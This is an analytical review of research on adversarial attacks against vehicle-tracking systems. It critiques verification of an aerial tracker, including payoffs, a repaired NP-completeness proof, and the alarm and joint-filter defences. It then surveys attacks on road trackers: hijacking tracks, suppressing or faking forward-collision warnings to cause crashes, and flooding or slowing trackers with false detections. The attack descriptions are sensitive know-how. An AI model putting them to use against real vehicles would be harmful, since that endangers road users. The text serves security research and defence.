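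The measure of deviation has also changed since the first paper. Sun and colleagues compared the locations on two tracks and offered four ways to combine the distances: their sum, their mean, the largest one, or the number of frames in which the distance exceeds a tolerance. These can give very different results. Over 20 frames, a track that is off by 6 pixels throughout has the same sum (120) and mean (6) as a track that is off by 60 pixels in two frames and correct in the rest. But the largest distance is 6 for the first track and 60 for the second, and with a tolerance of 10 pixels, the first has no frames over the limit and the second has two.

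The longer paper compares the filter's full states, which include velocity. With an error of 10 pixels in location and 5 pixels per frame in velocity, the distance is $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}$, or 11.2. This combines quantities in different units, though one can defend it because a track with the wrong velocity will soon be in the wrong place. Both papers measure deviation from the track that the system produces without an attack. If that track already follows the wrong car, an attack that corrects it counts as damage.

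### Searching every track

The algorithm starts from the state just before the attack and lists the detections near the predicted location. For each one, it runs the filter and records the combined payoff. It repeats this from every new state until the attack window ends. It then runs each track to the final step without further interference, because the deviation at the end isn't known until then.

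Next, it discards the tracks that stay within the tolerance and takes the lowest value among the others. It also returns the worst case that the tracker withstands, which the longer paper calls a representative track. This is the harmless track with the highest value below that minimum. In the example, it is the attack with a value of 3 for robustness and the track with a peak of 35 for resilience.

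The search visits the states level by level and stores them, so it never computes one twice. The longer paper gives the search's running time as linear in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the length of the attack. With four options in every frame, an attack on three frames produces 64 tracks, one on five frames produces 1,024, and one on twenty frames would produce about 1.1 trillion. Running DeepFool or DeepConcolic is a smaller problem because a detection has the same payoff whichever track leads to it, so the software needs to compute that payoff only once.

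The printed algorithm differs from the definitions in two places. First, it divides the total payoff by $u - l$, which gives an average per step. This doesn't change the ranking of tracks when the attack window is fixed, but it would give a long attack the same score as a short one with the same average. Second, if no track fails, the algorithm returns its starting value of 0, the worst possible score. It should return infinity, as the paper's results do in such a case, so the software presumably handles this correctly.

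### The knapsack proof

The abstract of the journal version of *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* states that the verification problems are NP-complete. Strictly, this applies to the yes-or-no version of the robustness problem, which asks whether some track has a total payoff of at most a given amount and deviates by more than the tolerance. A proposed track can be checked quickly by adding up its payoffs and deviations. The harder part of proving NP-completeness is showing that a fast method for this problem would also solve a problem already known to be hard.

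The researchers use the knapsack problem in its minimising form. A shopper can buy each of $n$ items once. Item $i$ costs $v_i$ and has capacity $g_i$, and the shopper wants to spend as little as possible on a total capacity above $W$:

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i c_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i c_i > W, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The proof builds a transition system with one step per item. At step $i$, the system can go to a state that means "item $i$ selected" or one that means "item $i$ not selected". The first adds $g_i$ to the deviation and the second adds nothing, so the deviation exceeds $W$ exactly when the capacity does.

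The costs don't work as printed. The "not selected" arrow comes first in the order and has a payoff of 0, while the "selected" arrow has a payoff of $v_i$. Under the definition of the combined payoff, taking an arrow costs the sum of the payoffs on the arrows before it, so selecting an item costs only the 0 on the "not selected" arrow. Every track in the construction therefore costs 0, because $v_i$ is never counted.

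Swapping the two payoffs fixes this. With $v_i$ on the "not selected" arrow and 0 on the other, selecting item $i$ adds $v_i$ to the total payoff and skipping it adds nothing. This also fits the tracker better, because "not selected" corresponds to the nearest detection, which the tracker takes unless the adversary hides it.

The second gap is that the printed construction has arrows only out of "selected" states, so a track that skips an item cannot continue. Adding the same pair of arrows, with the same payoffs and order, to every "not selected" state lets a track pick any combination of items. The original track skips every item and has zero cost. With both repairs, each combination of items corresponds to one track with the same cost and a deviation equal to the combination's capacity, and the proof works.

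It can be checked with three items that cost 3, 4 and 5 and have capacities of 4, 5 and 7, with $W$ set to 8. No single item has enough capacity. The cheapest solution is the first two items, which together have a capacity of 9 and cost 7. The cheapest track with a deviation above 8 also costs 7 in the repaired system, but it costs 0 in the printed one.

The repaired proof shows that the robustness problem is hard for transition systems in general. It is weaker evidence about the aerial tracker, because it uses freely chosen deviations that a Kalman filter may not be able to produce. Knapsack is also one of the easier hard problems, since a standard method solves it quickly when the numbers are small integers. However, the proof takes the payoffs as given, and finding the exact payoff of a single detection is also hard, as Marro and Lombardi proved for ReLU classifiers.

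The longer paper gives no construction for resilience. It notes that the problem minimises a maximum and cites a result that such problems are NP-hard. That class can be hard even if many problems in it are easy, and this one is easy when all the states are listed. The lowest peak with which any track can reach a state is the larger of the state's own deviation and the lowest such peak among the states that lead to it. One pass through the steps gives this value for every final state, and the answer is the lowest value among the final states that are off course. The work grows in proportion to the number of arrows, so the resilience problem can't be NP-complete on such a system unless P equals NP.

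This shortcut doesn't work for robustness, because both cost and deviation accumulate along the track. The lowest-cost path to a state may have too little deviation to be useful later, so remembering only that path isn't enough. Even for resilience, the shortcut wouldn't save much in practice. Different histories almost always leave the Kalman filter in different states, so tracks rarely merge and the number of states still explodes.

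### Whether the minimum is a guarantee

The researchers consider a track safe if the computed minimum is above a threshold $\theta$, in which case "no attacker can succeed with less cost than θ". This would hold if every payoff were the true minimal distance for its image. But DeepFool and DeepConcolic give only upper bounds on those distances, so the computed minimum is also an upper bound, and the true minimum could be below $\theta$.

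In the example, the found cost of diverting the track is 7 by hiding A and B, and 6 by hiding D. Suppose a verifier has also proved that hiding A costs at least 1, hiding B at least 1.5 and hiding D at least 3. The true cost is then between 2.5 and 7 for hiding A and B, and between 3 and 6 for hiding D. Hiding A, B and C can't cost less than hiding A and B, so it doesn't affect the minimum. The lowest-cost successful attack therefore costs at least 2.5, the lower of the two certified costs, and at most 6, the lower of the two found costs.

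With a threshold of 5, the researchers' test passes the track because 6 is greater than 5, although an attack might exist at 2.5. With a threshold of 2, the track is safe within the model, but only the certified bounds show this. With a threshold of 7, the track certainly fails because a known attack costs 6. The search with found costs can therefore prove that a track is vulnerable, but not that it is safe.

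The longer paper partly acknowledges this. It lists the attack algorithm as one of three sources of uncertainty, along with the norm for the deviation and the tolerances, because a more advanced algorithm gives a more accurate payoff and can change the verification result. To address this, it uses what it calls the most popular and powerful algorithms, and later it treats the distance that DeepFool finds as the minimum. DeepFool was among the weakest L2 attacks in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, so that distance could be far above the true minimum. If the algorithm overshot by the same factor on every image, the computed minimum would be too high by that factor, but the attacks would still be ranked correctly. Overshoot that varies between images can also put the wrong attack first.

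A tester could at least use the interval from 2.5 to 6 to decide where to spend more effort. A stronger attack on D's window might lower the upper bound, and a better proof for A or B might raise the lower bound. The tester could skip any track certified to need a change larger than 6, since it can't be the track that needs the smallest change. The certificates would have to use the same norm as the payoffs and the same detection threshold as the tracker.

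Overlapping windows also complicate the lower bound. If A and B share pixels, one change might hide both with a norm below 1 + 1.5. Whether or not the windows overlap, the joint norm is at least 1.5, the larger of the two certificates, because the part of the change inside B's window must be at least that large.

### Attacks outside the model

Even exact payoffs would cover only attacks that hide real vehicles, because the search includes no others. Huang and colleagues describe an adversary who attacks the network "without being noticed" and ask whether the system still functions with only minor loss of precision. Several other kinds of attack would fit that description equally well.

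The adversary could create a false vehicle detection instead of hiding a real one. If the tracked car's detection is 6 pixels from the predicted location and a false detection is 3 pixels from that location on the other side, the tracker takes the false one. The payoff formula would extend easily to this case, as the distance from an image of empty road to the nearest image that the network labels "vehicle". The adversary need only make the network accept one of the many false alarms from the background subtraction.

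Leaving out invented vehicles also makes the tracker look more predictable than it is. The longer paper argues that even an adversary with unlimited power at some step can cause only a known, limited set of deviations, because the tracker must choose among a finite number of real vehicles inside the gate. An adversary who can invent vehicles can put a detection wherever the background subtraction can be made to flag movement. The gate still limits how far the track moves in one frame, but the adversary could place a false detection near the gate's edge in each frame and lead the track away from every real car.

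The researchers also deliberately left out shifted detections. The work they cite to justify this is about keeping control systems stable under faults, but the aerial tracker has no control loop, and nothing in its design would detect a small, steady shift. Its second network outputs positions on a 15 by 15 map of a 45-pixel window, so moving a peak by one cell shifts the detection by 3 pixels. The filter is designed for errors of around 5 pixels that vary in direction. If every detection is off by 3 pixels to the same side, the track settles 3 pixels off, which adds up to an accumulated deviation of nearly 60 pixels over 20 frames.

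The payoff also assumes that the network gives a yes-or-no answer. In heavy traffic, the second network can report several vehicles from one window, and an adversary might want to erase one peak and leave the others, which does not correspond to any change of label. An adversary could also attack the stages before the networks, for example by making a car blend into the background so that the software never flags it, or by disturbing the points the software uses to align the frames.

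The search also assumes that hiding a car in one frame does not affect the detections and payoffs in later frames. Because the system reuses each frame, the same change might hide the car again later or make it easier to detect.

The search picks the smallest attack after running every track to its end, so it assumes an adversary who knows the future traffic. This simplification favours the adversary. Someone attacking a live feed would have to decide which cars to hide before seeing where they go, and would sometimes hide cars without diverting the track.

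## Experiments on the aerial tracking system

Sun and colleagues attacked the tracker before the group introduced payoffs. Their results, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2020, show where the attacked tracks went but not how large a change each attack needed.

### The first tests

They sampled tracks of up to 30 frames, or 24 seconds of video. In each test they picked a starting frame between 5 and 20 and used DeepConcolic to alter one to four successive frames so that the networks missed vehicles in them. They chose successive frames because they had found the tracker more sensitive to several misses in a row, probably because the gate widens with each miss.

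Some attacks pushed the track well off its original course. In another case, the track strayed but later returned to its original path. In that case, attacking frames 5 and 6 caused more deviation than attacking frames 11 and 12. Sun and colleagues conclude that some parts of a track are less robust than others, though they don't say why. By frame 5 the filter has had only a few detections from which to estimate the car's velocity, so a wrong detection may distort the estimate more. But the traffic around the car had also changed by frame 11, and one pair of attacks isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

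Attacking more frames didn't always help the adversary. In one case, altering frames 9 and 10 moved the track further from the original than altering frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty from components other than the networks. It could happen if the filter switches to a neighbouring car while the right one is hidden. If the adversary stops after frame 10, the neighbour's next detection keeps the filter on the wrong car. If the adversary also alters frame 11, the neighbour may be hidden too. The filter then has no detection to accept, so it widens its gate and may find the right car in frame 12.

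The published results are pictures of tracks, without a success rate or the number of tracks tested. They still answer the group's two questions. A single recovery shows that a mistake by the network doesn't always become a mistake by the system, and the attacks starting at frame 9 show that the number of altered frames doesn't determine the damage, though we don't know how often either happens.

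### From sampling to searching

Huang and colleagues replaced the sampled tests with a search. Their 2020 paper for the robotics conference IROS reports that the search could verify the tracker's robustness and produced useful counterexamples, which are attacks that push the track past the limit. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* extends the analysis to resilience and gives the detailed figures.

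The tracks have at most 20 steps, numbered 0 to 19. Attacks start between steps 4 and 12 and last one to four steps. For every attacked track, the researchers recorded the combined payoff, the accumulated deviation, the peak deviation and the deviation at the last step.

In one scene, the adversary hides the three detections nearest to the predicted location, for a combined payoff of 10.47. Hiding a fourth adds 10.11, almost as much as the first three combined, and brings the total to 20.58. The filter then has to take the most distant detection in the gate, but the track moves only a little further off. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness.

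The example shows that the gate limits how far a wrong detection can pull the estimate in one step, however large the payoff. But the comparison stops at the attacked step, and the paper doesn't report the accumulated deviation for either attack, although its definition of robustness depends on it. A track that is slightly off at step 6 may already be following another car, and its error can grow for the rest of the video.

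In the example of resilience, a one-step attack at step 8 with a payoff of 6.49 makes the tracker accept a detection in the opposite lane. The deviation peaks at step 9, and by step 12, about three seconds after the attack, the track is back on the right car. The wrong detection disturbs the filter's velocity estimate but does not reverse it, so the next prediction still moves in the original direction and leaves the oncoming car outside the gate. The gate also widens when it is empty, which makes it easier to pick up the right car again.

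This kind of recovery depends on where the wrong car is going. A car in the next lane, travelling in the same direction at a similar speed, would stay close to the predictions, and the filter could follow it indefinitely.

The paper uses two more tracks to separate robustness from resilience. One stays within a fixed deviation at every step but drifts further off over time, so the paper calls it robust but not resilient. The other exceeds the limit at step 9 and then recovers, so it is resilient but not robust. The limit applies to each step, not to the accumulated deviation. The drifting track also stays within the limit partly because the test ends after 20 steps. If the drift continued, it would eventually exceed any limit.

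### The 17 possible tracks

For one scene, the paper lists every track its search can produce by attacking steps 6, 7 and 8. There are 17, including the original, or about 2.6 choices per step. The table below sorts them by payoff. "Over the limit" means an accumulated deviation above 120, and "lost" means the track is also more than 1 away from the original at the last step.

| Track | Combined payoff | Accumulated deviation | Peak deviation | Deviation at the end | Outcome |
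|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | original track |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | within the limit |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | lost |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 | within the limit |
| 8 | 10.62 | 20.54 | 14.53 | 0.01 | within the limit |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | lost |
| 14 | 11.72 | 38.89 | 22.83 | 0.01 | within the limit |
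| 17 | 11.82 | 2,430.17 | 220.95 | 210.13 | lost |
| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 | over the limit, recovers |
| 15 | 12.61 | 5,462.11 | 936.97 | 936.97 | lost |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | within the limit |
| 7 | 13.27 | 50.95 | 29.91 | 0.01 | within the limit |
| 13 | 18.53 | 58.47 | 27.44 | 0.01 | within the limit |
| 2 | 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 | within the limit |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | over the limit, recovers |
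| 4 | 20.15 | 5,447.39 | 936.97 | 936.97 | lost |
| 1 | 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 | lost |

Eight of the 16 attacked tracks exceed the limit. Track 11 has the smallest payoff of the eight, so the robustness of the original track is 6.81. Track 11 ends about 54 pixels (27 metres) from where it should be. Its accumulated deviation averages 44 per step from step 8 onwards, as expected if the filter had settled on another car moving with the first. Tracks 4, 15 and 16 end over 900 pixels (nearly half a kilometre) away, presumably all on the same wrong car.

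The researchers chose both limits and say that users can set their own. In this scene, the choice hardly matters. Any limit from 25 to 530 on the accumulated deviation gives the same robustness, 6.81, because track 10 stays within it and track 11 does not. A limit between 531 and 5,467 would raise the robustness to 11.65, the value from track 16. The limit on the final deviation matters even less, since every track ends either within 0.07 of the original or more than 53 away.

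Payoff predicts damage poorly. Over the 16 attacked tracks, the rank correlation between payoff and accumulated deviation is 0.17. Tracks 3 and 15, for example, have almost the same payoff, 12.63 and 12.61, but their accumulated deviations are 7 and 5,462. Track 2 has nearly three times the payoff of track 11, but its accumulated deviation is only 103.

The longer paper compares tracks 9, 15 and 16 and concludes that the deviation is very likely to rise dramatically once the disturbance exceeds what the system can endure. Those three tracks fit that conclusion, but the rest of the table doesn't support it. Seven tracks with larger payoffs than track 16, including two with payoffs of 19.44 and 20.01, either stay within the limit or recover after slightly exceeding it.

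The order and combination of hidden detections seem to matter more than the total. Three pairs of tracks differ in payoff by exactly 6.81: tracks 10 and 9, tracks 14 and 13, and tracks 3 and 2. This suggests that in each pair the adversary hides one more detection, perhaps the same one that is hidden alone in track 11. Hiding the extra detection adds between 20 and 96 to the accumulated deviation in the three pairs, whereas the deviation in track 11 is 530. If the detection is the same, hiding other cars as well makes the attack less damaging, much as attacking three frames did less damage than attacking two in the earlier tests.

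### The representative values

For robustness, the representative track is track 10, the worst attack that the tracker withstands. Its payoff of 3.10 is the representative value. The paper treats this value as a bound within which the accumulated deviation is guaranteed to stay below 120.

The table's figures would allow a higher bound. An adversary limited to 6.80 can produce track 10 or leave the original track unchanged, just like one limited to 3.10, because the table lists no attacks between the two values. But the payoffs are only upper bounds on the true minimal distances, so even the lower figure isn't a guarantee.

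For resilience, the search takes the smallest peak deviation among the six lost tracks, 53.65, which tracks 1 and 11 share. The representative track is track 5, whose peak of 30.51 is the largest from which any track in this scene recovers. No track peaks between these two values, so the search doesn't show where in that range recovery becomes impossible.

The paper suggests that a defender who keeps the peak deviation at or below 30.51 can be sure that the track will recover. This is hard to apply because measuring the deviation requires the unattacked track, which a defender watching live video doesn't have. The peak is also a poor warning sign, because in tracks 1 and 11 it equals the deviation at the last step. By the time the deviation reaches 53.65, the filter has been following the wrong car for a while.

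Tracks 5 and 6 support the distinction between robustness and resilience, since both exceed the limit of 120 and then return to the right car. No track in the table stays within the limit but fails to recover, as every track that fails to recover has an accumulated deviation of at least 529.

### The norm and the pixel scale

The payoffs have no stated unit. The longer paper doesn't specify the norm in its payoff formula or the range of the pixel values, which could be 0 to 1 or 0 to 255, for example. It describes the payoff in the first example as the total perturbation added to the images, so the figures are presumably sums, although the printed algorithm divides by the length of the attack.

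The reported distances are most likely L2, since DeepFool ordinarily measures changes in L2 and the paper uses Euclidean distance elsewhere. They can't be L0 distances, which are whole numbers, because no sum of whole numbers, or average of up to four of them, equals 10.47. They also can't be L-infinity distances on a 0 to 1 scale, because those can't exceed 1 for any image, and the fourth detection in the first example added 10.11.

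The pixel scale still matters a great deal. Suppose the adversary spreads the full 6.81 evenly over one of the first network's windows. On a 0 to 1 scale, each value moves by 41 grey levels, which anyone would see. On a 0 to 255 scale, each moves by 0.16 of a grey level, and the change disappears when the software rounds the image to whole levels. An attack that concentrates the change on a few pixels could survive the rounding.

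A pixel scale of 0 to 1 also looks odd given the size of a car. Erasing a typical car from one frame takes an L2 change of about 1.5, so erasing it from all four frames in the window takes about 3. A payoff of 10.11 for a single detection is more than three times that. Either the images use a larger scale, the car stood out much more than a typical one, or the attack stopped far from the smallest change.

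Because the scale is missing, readers can't compare 6.81 with a distance for another network or judge whether an operator would notice the attack. The ranking of the 17 tracks would be the same at any scale, since rescaling multiplies every payoff by the same number.

### An alarm on rising uncertainty

The researchers then tried two changes to the tracker. One is a runtime monitor for the filter's uncertainty about the car's location. It adds the variances of the two position coordinates and raises an alarm if the total has risen since the previous step.

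With the suggested settings, this total settles at about 33 after several detections. If the next detection is missing, the filter skips its update and the total jumps to about 100. The alarm therefore catches any attack that empties the gate, so the adversary has to leave at least one detection for the filter to accept.

A wrong detection lowers the uncertainty as much as a correct one, so the monitor can't detect when the track jumps to another car. The paper also suggests that an observer could treat falling uncertainty as a sign that the system is managing a failure. But the uncertainty falls in the same way while the filter settles on the wrong car, so the observer could mistake a lost track for a recovering one.

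False alarms are another problem. Zhou and Maskell's detector missed about one moving vehicle in nine without an attack. If those misses were independent, about 90% of 20-frame tracks would contain at least one, and each miss would trigger the alarm on an otherwise empty road. Misses probably cluster around vehicles that are hard to see, which would leave many tracks with none, but the paper does not report how often the alarm sounds in normal use.

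### Joint Kalman filters

The monitor works best when traffic is sparse. For busier roads, the researchers gave the vehicles around the main target their own Kalman filters, an arrangement they call joint Kalman filters.

At each step, the software calculates how likely each detection is under each filter's prediction and sorts the detection-filter pairs from most to least likely. It then works down the list, matching each filter to at most one detection inside its gate and each detection to at most one filter. If a detection near the main target remains unassigned, the software looks for another unassigned detection close to it in the previous frame. If it finds one, it starts a new filter and uses the displacement between the two as the initial velocity. It drops a neighbour's filter when that vehicle moves too far from the main target.

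Suppose the adversary hides the main target, and a neighbouring car is 14 pixels from the main filter's prediction but 3 pixels from its own filter's prediction. Once both filters have settled, the neighbour's detection is about three and a half times as likely under its own filter as under the main one, so the tracker assigns it to the neighbour's filter. The main filter is left without a detection and follows its prediction until the attack stops. In the paper's example, it then resumes tracking the right car, whereas the original tracker switches to the nearest other vehicle.

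The two defences complement each other because the joint filters stop the main track from using a neighbour's detection, and the monitor detects the empty gate that results. Together they would presumably produce more false alarms in ordinary traffic, because a neighbour's detection would no longer hide a natural miss.

### Infinite robustness

The researchers repeated the search on the scene with 17 tracks. With both defences in place, only the original track remained. Since no attacked track was left to exceed the limit, the paper reports the robustness as infinite.

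The adversary can still hide the cars, with the same payoffs as before, but now no combination of hidden cars in steps 6 to 8 produces a track that counts as a successful attack. The paper acknowledges that an infinite payoff is theoretical and suggests using an oracle, a separate check of whether a very large change to an image is still valid.

The count also depends on treating an alarm as a defeat for the adversary. That is reasonable if the adversary wants to redirect the track secretly, but one who only wants a car to get away may not mind an alarm. The paper doesn't specify what the system does after an alarm, and if the adversary keeps the car hidden, the system eventually drops the track anyway.

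An adversary who can create a false vehicle detection might defeat both defences. No neighbouring filter would be tracking the false vehicle yet, so the main filter could accept the detection, and the update would keep the uncertainty low. The verification model excludes this attack, but a real car that has just pulled away from a traffic light could cause the same confusion, because the detector finds only moving vehicles and the car wouldn't have a filter yet.

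Resilience stayed at 53.65, with a representative value of 30.51. The paper explains that once the track has switched to a wrong target, the filter no longer has any history of the right one, and neither defence supplies it. This is a reasonable account of what the filter can do after an error, but resilience is formally defined, like robustness, as a minimum over the attacked tracks. If the defences have removed all of those tracks, resilience should be infinite too. The paper calculated robustness from the tracks that remained and resilience from tracks that the defences had eliminated, so the two results can't be compared as effects of the same change.

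To improve recovery, the researchers propose giving the tracker information about each vehicle's appearance and the road network. A tracker that stored the right car's appearance could search for it again after a mistake. However, each vehicle covers fewer than 10 by 10 pixels, so appearance alone may not help much.

### Curved paths

The joint filters worked well when the target drove straight but less well when the attack began on a bend. The Kalman filter assumes nearly constant velocity, so without detections its predicted track continues straight while the car follows the bend.

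If the filter starts with the right position and velocity, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour on a bend with a radius of 50 metres is about 2 pixels from a straight-line prediction after one frame, 10 after two and 22 after three. The right car would still be inside the widened gate after two missed frames, but another vehicle could easily be nearer to the prediction. The software may then assign the wrong detections and increase the deviation.

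The infinite robustness result therefore covers only one track in one scene. The researchers' observation about bends implies that the improved tracker can still go wrong elsewhere. They publish no payoffs for attacks on curved tracks, so it isn't clear how much the defences help there. They also don't report separate payoffs for the alarm and the joint filters in the scene where the two succeeded together.

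### How far the results extend

All of these experiments use the same 13-minute recording of one area. The papers do not report how many tracks the researchers examined, and only one scene has a complete table of payoffs. That scene's robustness of 6.81 could be typical, or the scene could be unusually easy or hard to attack. The number of cars near the target and their directions probably affect robustness a great deal.

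The researchers also simulated the adversary's access by altering recorded images, so they did not have to break into a camera feed. As printed, the search algorithm runs only the filter for each track and never processes a complete altered video, so it can't show whether a change around one car affects the tracking of another or carries over into later frames.

The preprint has also been useful in wider research on resilience. For example, *Technical Report* (2024), on time-bounded resilience, cites it, though a citation is not a test of the preprint's figures. Repeating the search on a few hundred scenes, with a stated norm and pixel scale, would show how much the robustness varies between tracks.

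## Attacks on trackers in cars and drones

The aerial studies measure an adversary's effort by the size of the changes to the images. Researchers who attack trackers in cars and drones have mostly used other measures, such as the number of altered frames, a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, or the distance a person can walk between two frames. Some try to move a track, others to make the tracker too slow to be useful or to swap two people's identities. Together, their results cover a wider range of conditions than the aerial experiments in which a tracker tolerates its detector's mistakes.

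### Tracker hijacking

Most road trackers follow many objects at once, with a Kalman filter for each. A matching step assigns new detections to existing tracks, usually by how much each detected box overlaps a predicted one. To guard against detector errors, the tracker starts a new track only after it has detected an object in several frames, and deletes an old track only after a longer run of frames without a match. For video at 30 frames a second, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended settings of 6 frames (0.2 seconds) to start a track and 60 frames (2 seconds) to delete one.

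With those settings, hiding a car is a poor attack because the detector has to miss the car in 60 frames in a row. Missing it in 59 of 60 (98.3%) isn't enough, so Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98%. No attack on detectors had come close to that rate. Their figure understates the difficulty. If each frame were an independent attempt, a 98.3% success rate would produce 60 misses in a row only 36% of the time, and a 90% chance of doing so would require a success rate of 99.8%.

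Their alternative, tracker hijacking, removes the car's real box from the detector's output and adds a similar box slightly to one side. The matching step assigns the shifted box to the same car, and the filter estimates that the car is moving sideways. If the track is far enough from the real car when the attack stops, the tracker no longer matches the two. The old track can then last for up to two seconds, showing a car that isn't there, while the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds.

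Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 clips hand-picked from 100 random ones in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. In ten, they tried to move a parked car's track into the road, and in the other ten, they tried to move the track of a car ahead out of the way. They needed to alter two to three frames on average. With three frames, hijacking the track succeeded nearly every time, whereas hiding the car succeeded at most 25% of the time, in cases where the vehicle's heading changed during the gap.

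Jia and colleagues measure the attack by the smallest number of frames that the adversary must alter. The changes stay inside a patch on the back of the car, but no norm limits their size. The evidence is fairly narrow because Jia and colleagues altered recorded video and did not test whether a hijacked track would make a car brake or crash. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) also note in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that the demonstration involved only one tracked object.

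### Why timing can matter more than the norm

A few shifted detections do more damage than dozens of missing ones because they change the filter's estimate of the car's velocity, and the position error then grows even if the adversary does nothing more. When a detection is missing, the filter predicts the car's position from its last estimated velocity, which works well if the car keeps going straight at the same speed.

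Once it has settled, the aerial tracker's filter moves its position estimate two thirds of the way to an accepted detection. Suppose a filter does this and also changes its velocity estimate, in pixels per frame, by a third of the gap. A car drives at constant speed, and in each attacked frame the adversary supplies a false detection 15 pixels to the left of the latest prediction.

| False detections in a row | Position error (pixels) | Velocity error (pixels per frame) | Error of the next prediction (pixels) |
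|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 | 60 |

With a settled gate of 17 pixels, the real car is still inside the gate after one false detection but well outside it after two. Hiding the same car for three frames would leave the prediction error at zero.

The pixel norm hardly matters in this example once the detector has reported the false box. A larger change to the image wouldn't move the track further, because the box has to stay inside the gate, and a smaller change that leaves the detector's output intact has no effect. The effect on the track depends on the false box's position, the frames in which it appears, and the filter's state beforehand.

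Jia and colleagues found it easier to make a tracker place parked cars in the road than to make it place leading cars outside it. From a moving vehicle, a parked car appears to drift outwards, so a false box on its inner side contradicts that apparent motion more strongly and makes the real car harder to match afterwards.

With a single altered frame, hijacking succeeded half the time when the filter's measurement-noise setting was 0.1 and 30% of the time when it was 0.01. One might expect the lower setting to make hijacking easier, because it makes the filter trust detections more. Perhaps it also makes the filter return more readily to the real detection after following a false one.

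Frame counts need as much care as norms because frame rates differ. Three frames last a tenth of a second in these clips but 2.4 seconds in the aerial video, which is long enough for a car to turn a corner.

### Planning an attack on collision warning

Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) attacks a version in which a Kalman filter combines camera and radar measurements of that vehicle's distance and velocity. The adversary knows the filter's parameters and changes the camera's measurements directly, without altering any images, while the radar's measurements stay correct.

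The adversary minimises the total squared change,

$$\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change to the measurements at step $t$. In some runs a cap also limits the largest change at any step. Another constraint tells the adversary to leave the warning lights alone until the moment of the attack, so that the driver notices nothing unusual.

Squaring the changes favors attacks that start early and spread the changes over several measurements. The sum of squares is 100 for a single change of 10, but only 20 for five successive changes of 2. The sum of unsquared norms, used in the aerial work, is 10 in both cases. Because the filter carries earlier errors forward, small early changes can contribute to a large effect later, when the adversary needs it.

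The adversary can't see future measurements, so at each step it predicts them, plans the rest of the attack and applies only the first change. Ma and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, at 20 steps a second. In one scenario, a car travelling at 27 metres a second approaches a slower one travelling at 17. Without an attack, the red warning comes in time for the driver to start braking 14.57 metres behind the other car, and the gap shrinks by 12.76 metres before the two speeds match. Delaying the warning by half a second leaves a gap of only 9.58 metres when braking starts, so the cars collide.

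With no time to plan, the attack suppressed nine of the ten red warnings with a total squared change of 7,100. With 1.25 seconds to plan, it suppressed all ten, and the total fell to 4,400. With the same lead time, a simple attack that always made the largest possible change needed a total of about 130,000 and disturbed the lights in 23 earlier steps.

In the other scenario, the attacker tries to trigger a false red warning so that the driver brakes and the car behind hits them. Planning again made the collision possible, but the total squared change rose from 33,000 to 76,000. The attack with the smaller change failed, so comparing the sizes of the changes without checking the outcomes would be misleading.

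These figures apply to the filter's inputs and don't measure how hard it would be to fool the camera's neural network. In the first scenario, suppressing every warning required a cap of at least 18, with most of the change made to velocity, in metres per second. The camera could then report that the car ahead is pulling away at 8 metres per second while the radar reports that it is approaching at 10. A check for disagreement between the two sensors would presumably catch this, but the simulated system simply combined their readings.

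### Flooding the tracker with false detections

In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) examined whether a Kalman filter and a matching step can reduce the effect of an attack on the detector. They combined two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, with four trackers: SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT. They used 300 consecutive frames from each of seven CARLA maps. The adversary knows the detector and can change each pixel value by up to 8 (presumably grey levels), a fixed L-infinity budget.

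The attack makes the detector report many small objects that aren't there. Wu and colleagues measured the result mainly with HOTA, which combines how accurately the system detects objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. For the four trackers with YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%. Another score, MOTA, starts at 100% and subtracts missed objects, false objects and identity switches as a share of the real objects. Its lowest value was −772.6%, or nearly nine errors for every real object.

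Wu and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise the tracking system, which is right for a flood like this one. The choice of detector also made far more difference than the choice of tracker, since the four trackers ended within about two points of each other. But both scores drop when there are false objects, even if every real car keeps its track, so they don't measure how many real tracks were lost. The study also doesn't compare the damage before and after the tracking stage, so it's unclear how much the filter absorbed.

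The tracker seems to tolerate some false detections. The attack adjusts its change by one step per frame, so false objects are rare at first, and Wu and colleagues report that these early false objects left tracking largely unaffected. Waiting several frames before starting a track lets a tracker ignore a stray detection, but not hundreds that persist.

They also tested a universal perturbation, a change that the adversary computes once and adds to every frame, but it was less effective. YOLOv3 labeled most of the false objects as birds and YOLOv4 labeled most of them as chairs, so a system that tracks only vehicles would often filter them out.

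### Delay as the aim

A flood of false detections can also slow a tracker down. A tracker compares every detection with every track, so 10 tracks and 10 detections require 100 comparisons, and 50 of each require 2,500. When tracks persist after their detections stop, false objects accumulate from frame to frame and add more comparisons.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that exploits the time a tracker waits before deleting a missing object. The attack creates false objects in different parts of the picture at different times and makes them reappear before the tracker deletes them. The adversary knows the detector's structure and weights but not the tracker's exact settings. On one graphics card, the attack raised the total processing time for SORT with a YOLOv5 detector to 1,082 milliseconds per frame, compared with 411 for an earlier attack on the detector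 alone.

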